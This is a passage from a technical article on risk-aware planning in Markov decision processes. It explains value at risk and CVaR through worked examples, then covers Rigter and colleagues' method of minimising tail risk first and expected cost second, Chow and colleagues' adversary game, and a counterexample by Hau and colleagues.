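The approach assumes that the best policy for the task in the agent's model is also best for the task in the real world. It also assumes that side effects depend on features the agent can observe. For example, a vehicle that cannot detect pedestrians cannot learn to slow down specifically for them. Saisubramanian and colleagues trained the vehicle on one 15-by-15 grid, tested it on five variations and reported a significant reduction in side effects.

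Under these assumptions, ranking the task first limits how much a badly learned penalty can hurt task performance. If the vehicle wrongly learns that dry roads splash pedestrians, the loss is at most the slack. But the ranking does not protect pedestrians in the same way, because with a slack of 2 in the example, the vehicle must still drive through one of the three puddles at full speed, even if people are standing beside all of them.

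## What changes when one of the objectives measures risk?

Most of the objectives so far have been expected totals, which are the same for a policy that always costs 20 and one that costs nothing in 95% of runs and 400 in the rest. Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2022), in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, give the example of a business deciding how much stock to buy. Large orders maximise expected profit but can lead to heavy losses when demand is low. Avoiding such losses requires an objective that measures risk.

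### Value at risk and its conditional version

Suppose a delivery has three possible total costs, with an average of 17.

| Total cost | Probability | Share of the worst 20% of runs | Reweighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | None | 0 |
| 20 | 0.2 | Half | 0.5 |
| 60 | 0.1 | Half | 0.5 |

The value at risk (VaR) is the cost threshold that marks off the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs:

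$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{z : P(C \le z) \ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

Suppose 70% of runs cost 10 or less, 20% cost 20, and 10% cost 60. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the value at risk is 20, the smallest cost that at least 80% of runs do not exceed. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. The worst 20% consists of all the runs that cost 60 and half of those that cost 20, so the CVaR is 40. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary expected cost, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it approaches the worst possible cost. Some sources give the level as $1-\alpha$, so a "95% CVaR" in finance has $\alpha = 0.05$.

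VaR does not reflect how bad the worst runs are. If the cost of 60 rose to 600, the VaR would still be 20, while the CVaR would rise to 310. Bäuerle and Ott's *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* gives a case where the two measures rank two actions differently. One action costs 0.5 for certain, and the other costs 0 or 2 with equal probability. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the risky action has the lower VaR (0 against 0.5) but the higher CVaR (2 against 0.5).

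Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) point out in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* that VaR can also penalise diversification. Suppose each of two independent loans loses 100 with probability 0.04. At $\alpha = 0.05$, each loan has a VaR of zero. Together they lose at least 100 with probability 0.0784, so their combined VaR is 100. By contrast, the CVaR of a combination never exceeds the sum of the separate CVaRs.

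Rockafellar and Uryasev's main contribution is a formula that turns CVaR into a minimisation:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_z \left\{ z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - z,\ 0)\big] \right\}.$$

Raising $z$ by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and reduces the second by $P(C > z)/\alpha$ times as much. The sum falls as long as more than a fraction $\alpha$ of runs have a cost above $z$, so the VaR is always a minimiser. For the delivery, the sum is $10 + (0.2 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 50)/0.2 = 45$ at $z = 10$, 40 at $z = 20$, and 45 at $z = 30$.

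The 1999 paper assumes that costs have a continuous distribution. In that case, CVaR is also the average of all costs at or above the VaR. For the delivery, this average would be about 33.3, which is too low because it includes all the runs that cost 20 instead of only half. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the theory to discrete outcomes like these.

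Another formula expresses CVaR as an expected cost under the worst permitted change to the probabilities:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_\xi\ \mathbb{E}[\xi C] \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le \xi \le \frac{1}{\alpha},\quad \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1.$$

The factor $\xi$ can differ between outcomes. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it can multiply a probability by at most five. The worst choice of $\xi$ raises the probability of a cost of 60 from 0.1 to 0.5 and puts the remaining 0.5 on a cost of 20, as in the last column of the table. The average cost is again 40.

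### Risk of the total or risk at each step

Rigter and colleagues distinguish static risk, which applies to the total cost of a run, from dynamic risk, which applies at each time step. A simple dynamic version puts CVaR inside the Bellman equation:

$$\rho(s) = \min_a\ \text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(C(s,a) + \rho(s')\big).$$

A planner can solve this equation on the original states, but the result is not the CVaR of the total cost. Suppose a run has ten steps, each of which independently costs 1 with probability ½ and 0 otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the CVaR of the total cost is about 6.2. The dynamic version considers only the worst half of the outcomes at every step, so its value is 10, a total that has probability 1/1,024.

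Dynamic risk may suit an agent that must justify each decision by the remaining risk. A user who cares about the worst 5% of journeys needs static risk, and CVaR below always means the CVaR of the total cost. The drawback, according to *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is that the best policy for static CVaR may have to depend on the history, unlike the best policy for a dynamic Markov risk measure.

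### Why pruning by state fails

Suppose a run first costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, then reaches the same state either way, where the agent chooses between two actions. The safe action costs 5. The risky action costs 0 with probability 0.8 and 20 with probability 0.2, an average of 4. There is no discounting, and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

| After a cost of 0 | After a cost of 10 | Total costs | CVaR | Expected cost |
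|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 5 (50%), 15 (50%) | 15 | 10 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0 (40%), 10 (40%), 20 (10%), 30 (10%) | 16 | 9 |
| Safe | Gamble | 5 (50%), 10 (40%), 30 (10%) | 14 | 9.5 |
| Gamble | Safe | 0 (40%), 15 (50%), 20 (10%) | 16 | 9.5 |

The best policy gambles only after a cost of 10. Those runs make up the worst half whatever the agent does next, so only their average cost matters, and gambling lowers it. After a cost of 0, playing safe keeps the total cost at 5, while gambling could raise it to 20 and put the run among the worst half.

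Pruning cannot represent this policy, because it must keep or remove each action for the state as a whole. If the planner removes "gamble", the CVaR is 15. If it removes "safe", the CVaR is 16. If it keeps both and then minimises expected cost, it always gambles, so the CVaR is again 16. Choosing at random does not help either, because an agent that gambles with probability $p$ regardless of the earlier cost has a CVaR of $15 + p$.

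The proof of pruning fails because CVaR, unlike an expected value, cannot be decomposed over time. The average of the conditional averages is the overall average, which *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) calls the tower property. Most static risk measures lack this property. On its own, the gamble has a CVaR of 8 and the safe action has a CVaR of 5, so a planner that considered only future costs would always choose the safe action. A planner using the dynamic version of CVaR would also choose it.

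### How much must the agent remember?

The agent does not need to remember its whole history. Since CVaR is itself a minimum over $z$, a planner can minimise over policies and $z$ in either order:

$$\min_\pi \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C^\pi) = \min_z \left\{ z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\min_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\max(C^\pi - z,\ 0)\big] \right\}.$$

For a fixed $z$, the inner problem is to minimise the expected amount by which the total cost exceeds $z$. Bäuerle and Ott prove that the agent needs to know only its current state and how much of the threshold is left. Each cost $c$ changes the remaining threshold from $y$ to $y - c$, or to $(y-c)/\gamma$ with discounting. The state and the remaining threshold form an augmented state for which an ordinary Bellman equation holds.

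In the gamble example, suppose $z$ is 5:

- After a cost of 0, the remaining threshold is 5. Playing safe does not exceed it, while gambling exceeds it by $0.2 \times 15 = 3$ on average, so the agent plays safe.
- After a cost of 10, the remaining threshold is −5. The expected excess is 10 for playing safe and $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 25 = 9$ for gambling, so the agent gambles.

The average excess is 4.5, and the formula gives $5 + 4.5/0.5 = 14$, as in the table. Once the accumulated cost reaches the threshold, every further unit of cost adds one unit of excess, so the agent minimises its expected remaining cost.

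To find the best starting threshold, the planner works backwards through the augmented states, which gives the smallest expected excess for every threshold at once. It then chooses the $z$ that minimizes the whole expression. Bäuerle and Ott assume non-negative, bounded costs and prove results for both finite and infinite horizons.

Adding the remaining threshold to the state takes more computation. If costs are whole numbers and $z$ is at most 100, there are about a hundred times as many augmented states as original ones. If costs can take any value, the remaining threshold is continuous and the planner usually has to approximate. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a survey of risk in control problems, also notes the extra computation.

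Optimising VaR requires similar memory. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) does this by solving problems that minimise a probability, where the best action depends on a threshold minus the rewards received so far.

The reweighting formula leads to another kind of augmented state, which contains a risk level between 0 and 1 instead of a cost. Godbout and Durand (2025) explain in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the risk level's fixed range attracted researchers. However, Hau and colleagues show that planners that use this risk level can return suboptimal policies, a problem that does not affect methods based on the cost so far.

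An agent can also go wrong when it recalculates its plan partway through. After a cost of 10, the original plan is to gamble. If the agent instead minimised the CVaR of its remaining cost at $\alpha = 0.5$, it would compare 8 with 5 and play safe. This is called time inconsistency, where a plan that is best at the start no longer looks best later, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Bäuerle and Ott point out that the inconsistency disappears if the agent fixes the threshold instead of $\alpha$. The agent then keeps minimising the expected excess over its remaining threshold.

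Gambling after bad luck may still seem reckless, because it leads to a total cost of 30 in 10% of runs, while always playing safe never costs more than 15. Gambling has the lower CVaR here because CVaR averages over the worst half of runs and ignores how costs vary within that half. A user who objects can choose a smaller $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, gambling after a cost of 10 gives a CVaR of 30, so always playing safe is best.

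### What CVaR leaves undecided

Ties in CVaR are much more common than ties in expected totals, because policies that differ only below the tail have the same CVaR.

Suppose the agent in the gamble example has a third action, a coin toss that costs 0 or 9 with equal probability. After a cost of 10, gambling is still best, with an average cost of 4 against 4.5 for the toss. After a cost of 0, the toss gives a total of 0 or 9. Both are below the total of any run that began with 10, so the CVaR remains 14. The toss costs half a unit less on average than playing safe, which lowers the expected total from 9.5 to 9.25. Gambling after a cost of 0 would lower the expected total further, but it would raise the CVaR to 16.

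A planner that minimises only CVaR may therefore incur unnecessary costs in runs that are going well. Another example in Bäuerle and Ott's paper has two decisions, $\alpha = 0.5$ and a discount factor of 0.4. The agent can finish at a cost of 0.5, or make a free move that leaves it where it is half the time and otherwise leads to a cost of 1 at the next step. If it starts with the free move, the worst half of the runs have a discounted cost of 0.4. If the agent stays where it is, it can make another free move or incur the cost of 0.5 for no benefit, and the CVaR is 0.4 either way. The expected cost is 0.2 if it makes the second free move and 0.3 if it doesn't.

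Rigter and colleagues show that several policies can share the lowest CVaR, and they propose choosing the one among them with the lowest expected cost. Their algorithm switches to a policy with lower expected cost once a run can no longer affect the CVaR. Such an algorithm needs to track costs because, as the gamble example shows, whether an action can worsen the CVaR depends on the costs already incurred.

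### Expected cost first, variance second

If expected cost comes first, pruning works as before. Every remaining policy has the same expected cost $V_1^*(s)$ from each state $s$, and the planner can use a risk measure to choose among them.

Variance is the oldest choice of risk measure. Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, credits Mandl (1971) and Jaquette (1973) with proposing it as a way to break ties between policies with the best mean. Jaquette (1973), in *Markov Decision Processes with a New Optimality Criterion*, ranks all the moments of the total return (the averages of its powers). The planner first maximises the mean, then minimises the average square, then maximises the average cube, and so on. Among policies with the same mean, the one with the lowest average square also has the lowest variance. Jaquette proves that some stationary policy is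 optimal in this sense and gives an algorithm that finds all such policies in finitely many steps.

To derive an equation for the variance, let $G$ be the total discounted cost from state $s$ under a stationary policy with values $V$. If the agent takes action $a$ and moves to $s'$, then $G = C(s,a) + \gamma G'$, where $G'$ is the total cost from $s'$. The variance of $G$ has two parts: the variance of its expected value across the possible next states, and the average variance that remains once the next state is known. Writing $\sigma^2(s)$ for the variance from $s$,

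$$\sigma^2(s) = \text{Var}_{s'}\big[C(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\gamma^2\sigma^2(s')\big].$$

The cost $C(s,a)$ is fixed once the action is chosen, so it adds nothing to the variance. This leaves

$$\sigma^2(s) = h(s,a) + \gamma^2\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\sigma^2(s'), \qquad h(s,a) = \gamma^2\,\text{Var}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big].$$

This has the form of a Bellman equation with step cost $h$ and discount factor $\gamma^2$. The discount factor is squared because multiplying a random quantity by $\gamma$ multiplies its variance by $\gamma^2$. Sobel proves the formula by expanding the square and notes that the argument above, suggested by Daniel Heyman, also works. *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process* (2018) uses a compact version of the formula to analyse how much data a learner needs.

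So far, the equation only evaluates a given policy. Using it to choose one is normally difficult, because $h$ depends on the values $V$, which change with the agent's later actions. After pruning, however, $V$ equals $V_1^*$ for every remaining policy, so the planner can calculate $h$ in advance and solve

$$\sigma^2_*(s) = \min_{a \in A_2(s)}\left\{h(s,a) + \gamma^2\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\sigma^2_*(s')\right\}.$$

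This is an ordinary MDP on the original states. Randomising does not reduce the variance, because the surviving actions in a state have the same expected total, so a random choice between them only averages their variances.

Xia (2017), in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, proves a more general result in which the user can replace the best mean with any achievable expected total for each state. The deterministic stationary policies that match these totals are again those that choose from a fixed list of actions in each state, and minimising variance among them is an MDP with discount factor $\gamma^2$.

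An example adapted from Xia, with one action left out, has two states and a discount factor of ½. Each action earns a reward and either moves the agent to the other state or keeps it in the same one. The best expected totals are 2.5 from state 1 and 4.5 from state 2.

| State | Chance of moving | Reward | Expected total | Keep? | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¼ | 1 | 2.5 | Yes | 3/16 |
| 1 | ½ | ¾ | 2.5 | Yes | ¼ |
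| 2 | ¼ | 2½ | 4.5 | Yes | 3/16 |
| 2 | ½ | 2 | 3.75 | No | – |
| 2 | ¾ | 3 | 4.5 | Yes | 3/16 |
| 2 | 1 | 3¼ | 4.5 | Yes | 0 |

The two values differ by 2, so an action that moves with probability $p$ has $h = ¼ × p(1-p) × 2^2 = p(1-p)$. The lowest-variance policy moves with probability ¼ in state 1 and always moves in state 2. Its variances are about 0.235 in state 1 and 0.059 in state 2. The highest-variance policy of the six remaining has the same means, but its variances are 0.324 and 0.265.

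Sobel gives an example in which a planner cannot compare continuations by variance alone because their means differ. An agent in a state with no reward can stay there or move to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The discount factor is ½. Always staying has a return of 0 and moving at once has a return of 1, both with zero variance. Suppose the agent first takes an action that moves it with probability $p$. If it plans to move at the next step after a failure, its return is 1 or ½, with a variance of $p(1-p)/4$. If it plans to stay forever after a failure, its return is 1 or 0, with a variance of $p(1-p)$. The two continuations both have zero variance, but the overall variances differ because the continuations have different means.

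In general, trading off mean against variance is much harder than ranking the mean first. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) notes that the general problem lacks a principle of optimality that would support a simple recursive method, and proves that several versions are NP-hard.

The idea also extends to runs that end at a target. *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) adapts Sobel's equations to stochastic shortest path problems. *Markov Decision Programming* (Liu and Liu, 1997) gives an algorithm for ranking moments in a model that stops at a target. *First Passage Optimality and Variance Minimisation of Markov Decision Processes* (Wu and Guo, 2015) uses variance to choose among policies with the best expected value when the discount factor can vary.

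### Expected cost first, CVaR second

When CVaR is the second objective, the agent still needs to remember the cost so far. The policies that remain after pruning have the same mean, but their tails can differ, and an action's effect on the tail depends on the cost already accumulated.

Suppose a run first costs 0 or 6 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between action A, which costs 4 with probability 0.9 and 14 with probability 0.1, and action B, which costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. Both cost 5 on average, so pruning for expected cost keeps both. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and no discounting, the possible policies have the following CVaRs:

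| After a cost of 0 | After a cost of 6 | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 11.4 |
| B | B | 13 |
| B | A | 11 |
| A | B | 11.8 |

The best policy has a threshold of 10. After a cost of 0, the policy chooses B, which can never exceed the threshold, while A exceeds it by 4 in one run in ten. After a cost of 6, the remaining threshold is 4, and the policy chooses A, which exceeds that threshold by 1 on average, compared with 3 for B. A planner that ranked variance second would always choose A, because A's variance is 9 and B's is 25, and would get a CVaR of 11.4.

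The planner can still prune actions on the original states first, then add the remaining threshold to the state and minimise CVaR over the actions that are left. Bäuerle and Ott's theorem applies to the pruned MDP because it allows each state to have its own set of permitted actions. Pruning leaves fewer actions to consider in the computationally demanding CVaR stage, and the planner can skip that stage if only one action remains in each state.

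In one special case, variance gives the same answer without the extra memory. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that when losses are normally distributed with the same mean, minimising variance also minimises VaR and CVaR for $\alpha$ up to 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.05$, for example, CVaR is the mean plus about 2.06 standard deviations. Variance is therefore a reasonable substitute if the total costs of all the remaining policies are close to normal, as they may be when a run adds up many small, nearly independent costs, but a poor one when the main danger is a rare, very high cost.

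## How can a planner minimise tail risk first and expected cost second?

Among all the policies that achieve the lowest CVaR, Rigter and colleagues look for the one with the lowest expected total cost:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[C^{\pi}] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C^{\pi}) = \min_{\pi'}\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C^{\pi'}).$$

The policies may depend on the whole history. An earlier version of the paper, *Lexicographic Optimisation of Conditional Value at Risk and Expected Value* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021), gives the example of an automated taxi. The main roads are fastest on average, but a rare traffic jam can make a journey extremely long, so a taxi that minimises CVaR keeps to quiet side streets. If the journey goes well, the taxi may reach a point where even a delay on the main roads could not make the journey one of the worst. It can then take the main roads.

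To let the planner recognise that point, Rigter and colleagues use a game that Chow, Tamar and colleagues developed in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) for minimising CVaR alone.

### An adversary with a limited budget

The game is based on the fact that CVaR equals the highest expected cost that can result from changing the outcome probabilities, when none may grow by a factor of more than $1/\alpha$. In an MDP, each outcome is a whole run, and its probability is a product of transition probabilities. After each of the agent's actions, an adversary multiplies the probability of each possible next state $s'$ by a factor $\xi(s')$. The product of these factors along a run must not exceed $1/\alpha$.

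To enforce this limit, the planner adds a number $y$ to the state. It starts at $\alpha$ and changes to $y\,\xi(s')$ when the agent moves to $s'$. The largest factor the adversary can still apply is $1/y$, so a large factor now leaves less for later. The Bellman equation of the game is

$$V(s,y) = \min_a\Big\{C(s,a) + \max_{\xi}\sum_{s'}\xi(s')\,T(s,a,s')\,V\big(s',\,y\,\xi(s')\big)\Big\},$$

$$\text{where}\quad 0 \le \xi(s') \le \frac{1}{y} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s'}\xi(s')\,T(s,a,s') = 1.$$

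The second condition keeps the new probabilities summing to one. At $y = 1$, the adversary cannot change the probabilities, so the agent minimises expected cost. At $y = 0$, the factors have no upper limit, so the adversary can always choose the worst possible next state.

In the gamble example from the previous section, a run first costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the agent then either pays 5 or takes a gamble that costs 4 on average and 20 at worst. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the adversary doubles the probability of the initial cost of 10, which makes that cost certain.

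- After a cost of 10, $y$ is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. The agent compares expected costs of 5 and 4, and gambles.
- After a cost of 0, $y$ is $0.5 \times 0 = 0$. The agent compares worst cases of 5 and 20, and plays safe.

The value of the game is $10 + 4 = 14$, which equals the lowest CVaR found earlier. Chow and colleagues state that the two are always equal, and Rigter and colleagues rely on this. However, Hau and colleagues later found that the game can lead to suboptimal policies.

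The limit on the whole product makes the game less pessimistic than applying CVaR at every step. In the earlier ten-step example, the dynamic version in effect lets the adversary double the probability of a cost at each step, which multiplies the probability of the worst run by 1,024, whereas in Chow and colleagues' game the adversary can at most double that probability.

Chow and colleagues also interpret the factors as errors in the model, so a policy with a low CVaR should tolerate some of these errors. They tested this with a vehicle crossing a grid with 80 obstacles. After planning on one map, they shifted some obstacles by one cell and ran each policy 400 times. The policy that minimised expected cost failed in more than 120 runs, while one that minimised CVaR at $\alpha = 0.11$ failed in five. On successful runs, the second policy's cost was about 4% higher.

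### Runs outside the tail

Rigter and colleagues illustrate their improvement with an example where $\alpha$ is 0.1. From the start, the agent moves to state $s_1$ with probability 0.9 or to $s_2$ with probability 0.1, and going through $s_2$ costs 10. The adversary can multiply a probability by up to ten, so it raises the probability of $s_2$ to 1 and lowers that of $s_1$ to 0. The lowest CVaR is therefore 10.

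At $s_1$, the agent can choose action $c$, $d$ or $e$. Action $c$ can lead to a total cost of 20, while $d$ and $e$ never lead to more than 10. Action $e$ has the lowest worst-case cost, but $d$ has a lower expected cost than $e$. The table shows illustrative costs that fit this description.

| Action at $s_1$ | Cost | Worst case | Mean | CVaR from the start | Expected cost from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
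| $c$ | 0 (90%) or 20 (10%) | 20 | 2 | 19 | 2.8 |
| $d$ | 0 (70%) or 10 (30%) | 10 | 3 | 10 | 3.7 |
| $e$ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5.5 |

The best lexicographic choice is $d$, but Chow and colleagues' planner chooses $e$ because $y$ is zero at $s_1$ and the agent plans for the worst case. This doesn't change the value of the game, which gives $s_1$ zero weight, but it does affect the real agent, which reaches $s_1$ in 90% of runs. Rigter and colleagues call this policy "CVaR-Worst-Case".

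They prove that the agent can safely change its behaviour in such runs. To maximise the expected cost, the adversary must apply the full factor of $1/\alpha$ to every run that costs more than the VaR. A run with zero weight therefore costs no more than the VaR. If the history so far has zero weight, so does every way the run could continue under the original policy. Continuing with that policy therefore keeps the total cost within the VaR, so at least one safe option exists.

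Any other continuation that always keeps the total within the VaR also preserves the CVaR. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with $z$ fixed at the VaR, the new continuation adds nothing to the expected excess over $z$, so the CVaR cannot rise. It cannot fall either, because it was already as low as possible.

The choice of threshold also matters in this example. With the costs in the table, exactly 90% of runs cost 5 if the agent chooses $e$, so the VaR by Rigter and colleagues' definition is 5, not the 10 they give. A threshold of 5 would rule out $d$, but every $z$ from 5 to 10 gives the same CVaR in the formula, so the planner can safely use 10.

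### Which actions are allowed?

To find the safe actions, the planner calculates the lowest worst-case cost from each state:

$$V_{\text{worst}}(s) = \min_a Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a), \qquad Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) = C(s,a) + \max_{s':\,T(s,a,s')>0} V_{\text{worst}}(s').$$

If the run has cost $c$ so far, the allowed actions are

$$A(s,c) = \{a : c + Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) \le \text{VaR}_\alpha\}.$$

An allowed action never leads to a state with no allowed actions, because the agent can always follow the worst-case policy afterwards, though it does not have to. Which actions are allowed depends on the cost so far. With a VaR of 10, an action with a worst case of 7 is allowed after a cost of 3 but not after a cost of 4. The planner therefore adds the cost so far to the state and solves an ordinary MDP, minimising expected cost over the allowed actions.

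The full algorithm has five steps:

1. Solve the game to find the CVaR policy and the adversary's factors.
2. Simulate the CVaR policy many times to estimate its VaR.
3. Find the policy with the lowest expected cost that uses only allowed actions.
4. Begin each run with the CVaR policy, updating $y$ and the cost so far after every step.
5. If the agent enters a state to which the adversary gave a factor of zero, switch to the policy from step 3 for the rest of the run.

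The worst case includes every possible outcome, however unlikely. Suppose every route to the goal ends at a door that opens with probability ½ on each attempt, and each attempt has a cost. No policy then has a maximum cost, so any run that has not reached the goal could still cost more than the VaR. The adversary therefore always gives such a run some weight, and the agent never switches.

### What the planner approximates

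Both $y$ and the cost so far are continuous, so Rigter and colleagues calculate the game's values at 30 levels of $y$ and the second policy's values at 100 levels of cost, and interpolate between levels.

For the game, they follow Chow and colleagues, who interpolate $y$ times the value instead of the value itself. In the delivery example from the previous section, the CVaR is 60 at $y = 0.1$ and about 33.3 at $y = 0.3$. A straight line between these values gives about 46.7 at $y = 0.2$, but the correct answer is 40. Multiplying by $y$ first gives 6 and 10, whose midpoint is 8, and dividing by 0.2 gives exactly 40. This works because $y$ times the CVaR is piecewise linear in $y$ when the costs are discrete.

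With many possible costs, the segments can be short and some error remains. Chow and colleagues prove that interpolation never overestimates the value of the game, and that the error shrinks as the levels get closer together. But their error bound contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it gives no guarantee for the undiscounted problems that Rigter and colleagues solve.

The VaR is also an estimate, because finding it exactly would mean examining a very large number of histories. If the estimate is too high, the agent may take actions that raise the CVaR. If it is too low, the agent loses some safe actions and may have none left. In the example with $s_1$ and $s_2$, a batch of 1,000 simulated runs gives an estimate of 5 if at most 100 of them pass through $s_2$, and 10 otherwise, so whether the planner allows $d$ would depend on chance.

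### Four tests

Rigter and colleagues tested the method on four problems:

- **Inventory control.** A shop decides how much stock to buy at each of ten stages. Each item costs 1 to buy and sells for 3, and each unsold item costs 1 to store. Demand changes at random from stage to stage. The total cost is 400 minus the profit, so a cost above 400 is a loss.
- **Betting game.** The agent starts with 5 units of money and can bet up to 5 at each of ten stages. It wins with probability 0.7, loses with probability 0.25 and hits a jackpot of ten times the bet with probability 0.05. The total cost is 100 minus the money left at the end.
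- **Deep sea treasure.** A submarine has 15 steps to find treasure on a grid, and its moves sometimes go off course. Travelling further can lead to more valuable treasure but increases the risk of finding none.
- **Navigation.** A car crosses Los Angeles on a network built from 263 traffic sensors, with rare, severe traffic jams added to the historical data. The cost is the journey time in minutes.

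They ran each policy 20,000 times. Each cell in the table gives the CVaR followed by the expected cost.

| Problem | $\alpha$ | Game alone | Game with switching | Expected cost only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 0.02 | 386.49 / 286.18 | 386.92 / 250.38 | 416.42 / 235.62 |
| Betting | 0.02 | 95.0 / 95.0 | 95.0 / 95.0 | 100.0 / 58.26 |
| Treasure | 0.02 | 502.25 / 402.74 | 502.98 / 352.06 | 575.0 / 315.15 |
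| Navigation | 0.02 | 210.20 / 167.35 | 211.16 / 164.14 | 315.99 / 120.19 |
| Inventory | 0.2 | 360.65 / 272.51 | 360.29 / 250.08 | 370.54 / 235.62 |
| Betting | 0.2 | 91.97 / 82.95 | 91.86 / 75.63 | 97.36 / 58.26 |
| Treasure | 0.2 | 422.29 / 349.45 | 422.80 / 340.12 | 453.07 / 315.15 |
| Navigation | 0.2 | 172.05 / 134.12 | 171.58 / 132.77 | 217.86 / 120.19 |

In inventory control at $\alpha = 0.02$, switching raised the average profit from about 114 with the game alone to about 150. The CVaR stayed near 386.5, and the small difference is within sampling error. Minimising expected cost alone earned an average profit of 164 but lost about 16 on average in the worst 2% of runs. Switching therefore closed about 70% of the gap in average profit between the game alone and minimising expected cost alone.

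In the betting game at $\alpha = 0.02$, the new method cannot improve on the CVaR policy. That policy never bets, so every run costs 95 and the VaR is also 95. Any first bet could lose money and raise the cost above 95, so the agent cannot make one. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the CVaR policy does bet, and a jackpot usually gives the agent enough money to be sure of staying within the VaR. The policy that optimises only CVaR then stops betting, while the new method bets aggressively and lowers the expected cost from 82.95 to 75.63.

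In the navigation problem at $\alpha = 0.02$, switching saved about three minutes on average, while the gap between the game alone and the policy that is fastest on average was 47 minutes. Even this was a relatively favourable case. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2023) reports that some other pairs of start and goal gave no improvement. A faster route helps only if the agent can be sure, partway through the journey, that taking it will keep the total time within the VaR.

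The nearly equal CVaRs support the claim that switching does no harm. They do not show that the CVaRs are the lowest possible, because both methods start with the same policy from the same game.

The table below gives the computation times in seconds.

| Problem | Expected cost only | Game alone | Game with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 8,303 | 19,637 | 48,527 |
| Betting | 34.5 | 6,215 | 6,526 |
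| Treasure | 505 | 8,156 | 10,653 |
| Navigation | 1,876 | 18,327 | 23,020 |

Switching added 5% to about 30% to the computation time for three of the problems, but for inventory control it more than doubled the time, to 13.5 hours. In the betting game, almost all the extra time over ordinary planning came from solving the game. Rigter and colleagues hope to reduce these times with a heuristic search that does not visit every state.

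### Limits and weighted mixes

A planner can also minimise expected cost while keeping the CVaR below a fixed limit. Rigter and colleagues object that it may be hard to choose a limit that is achievable and gives the right amount of caution. In their inventory control tests at $\alpha = 0.02$, the lowest CVaR was about 386, so probably no policy could meet a limit of 380.

But a limit can also be a more accurate description of what the user wants. A shop that would be content to break even in its worst 2% of runs could set a limit of 400. Under the strict ranking, the planner must instead secure a profit of about 13 in those runs, even if a higher CVaR would allow a better average. The limit could raise the average profit by at most about 15, which is the gap between the lexicographic policy's average and the best average. A slack of about 13 on the CVaR would have the same effect as the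 limit, but Rigter and colleagues' method does not include slack.

A third option is to minimise a weighted sum of expected cost and CVaR. Rigter and colleagues point out that this may accept a worse CVaR to lower the expected cost. In the gamble example with the added coin toss, the lexicographic policy has a CVaR of 14 and an expected cost of 9.25, while always gambling has a CVaR of 16 and an expected cost of 9. A planner that minimises $w \times \text{CVaR}$ plus expected cost chooses the lexicographic policy when $w$ is above ⅛ and always gambles when $w$ is below ⅛.

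As with ordinary rewards, a large enough weight on the first objective gives the lexicographic result in any finite problem with a fixed number of steps. This is because, if the agent can use its history, some deterministic policy always minimises the weighted sum, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies. But again, the user does not know the necessary weight in advance. Chow and colleagues also suggest solving problems with a CVaR limit by minimising a weighted sum and adjusting the weight until the policy meets the limit.

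For larger problems, Rigter suggests that a weighted sum may be more sensible than a strict ranking. His method can guarantee that the CVaR stays optimal only with exact solutions over the whole state space, so sample-based search and reinforcement learning cannot provide that guarantee.

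## Is the tail-risk-first method correct, and which methods are exact?

The tail-risk-first method is not correct in general. Rigter and colleagues start from the policy that solves Chow and colleagues' adversary game, assuming that the game's value equals the lowest achievable CVaR. Hau and colleagues proved that the two can differ, however finely the planner divides the risk levels. When they differ, that policy may not minimise CVaR, and the second stage may not correct the error.

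### Four instead of zero

Hau and colleagues use rewards, so CVaR here is the average reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs, and higher is better. Their counterexample has a single step and $\alpha = 0.5$. The agent starts in state $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability. In $s_2$ it earns 10. In $s_1$ it can pass, which earns 0, or bet, which loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6.

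If the agent passes, the worst half of the runs are those that start in $s_1$, so the CVaR is 0. If it bets, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs that lose 50 and another 30% that earn 10, so the CVaR is $(0.2 \times (-50) + 0.3 \times 10)/0.5 = -14$. Choosing at random does not help, so the best achievable CVaR is 0.

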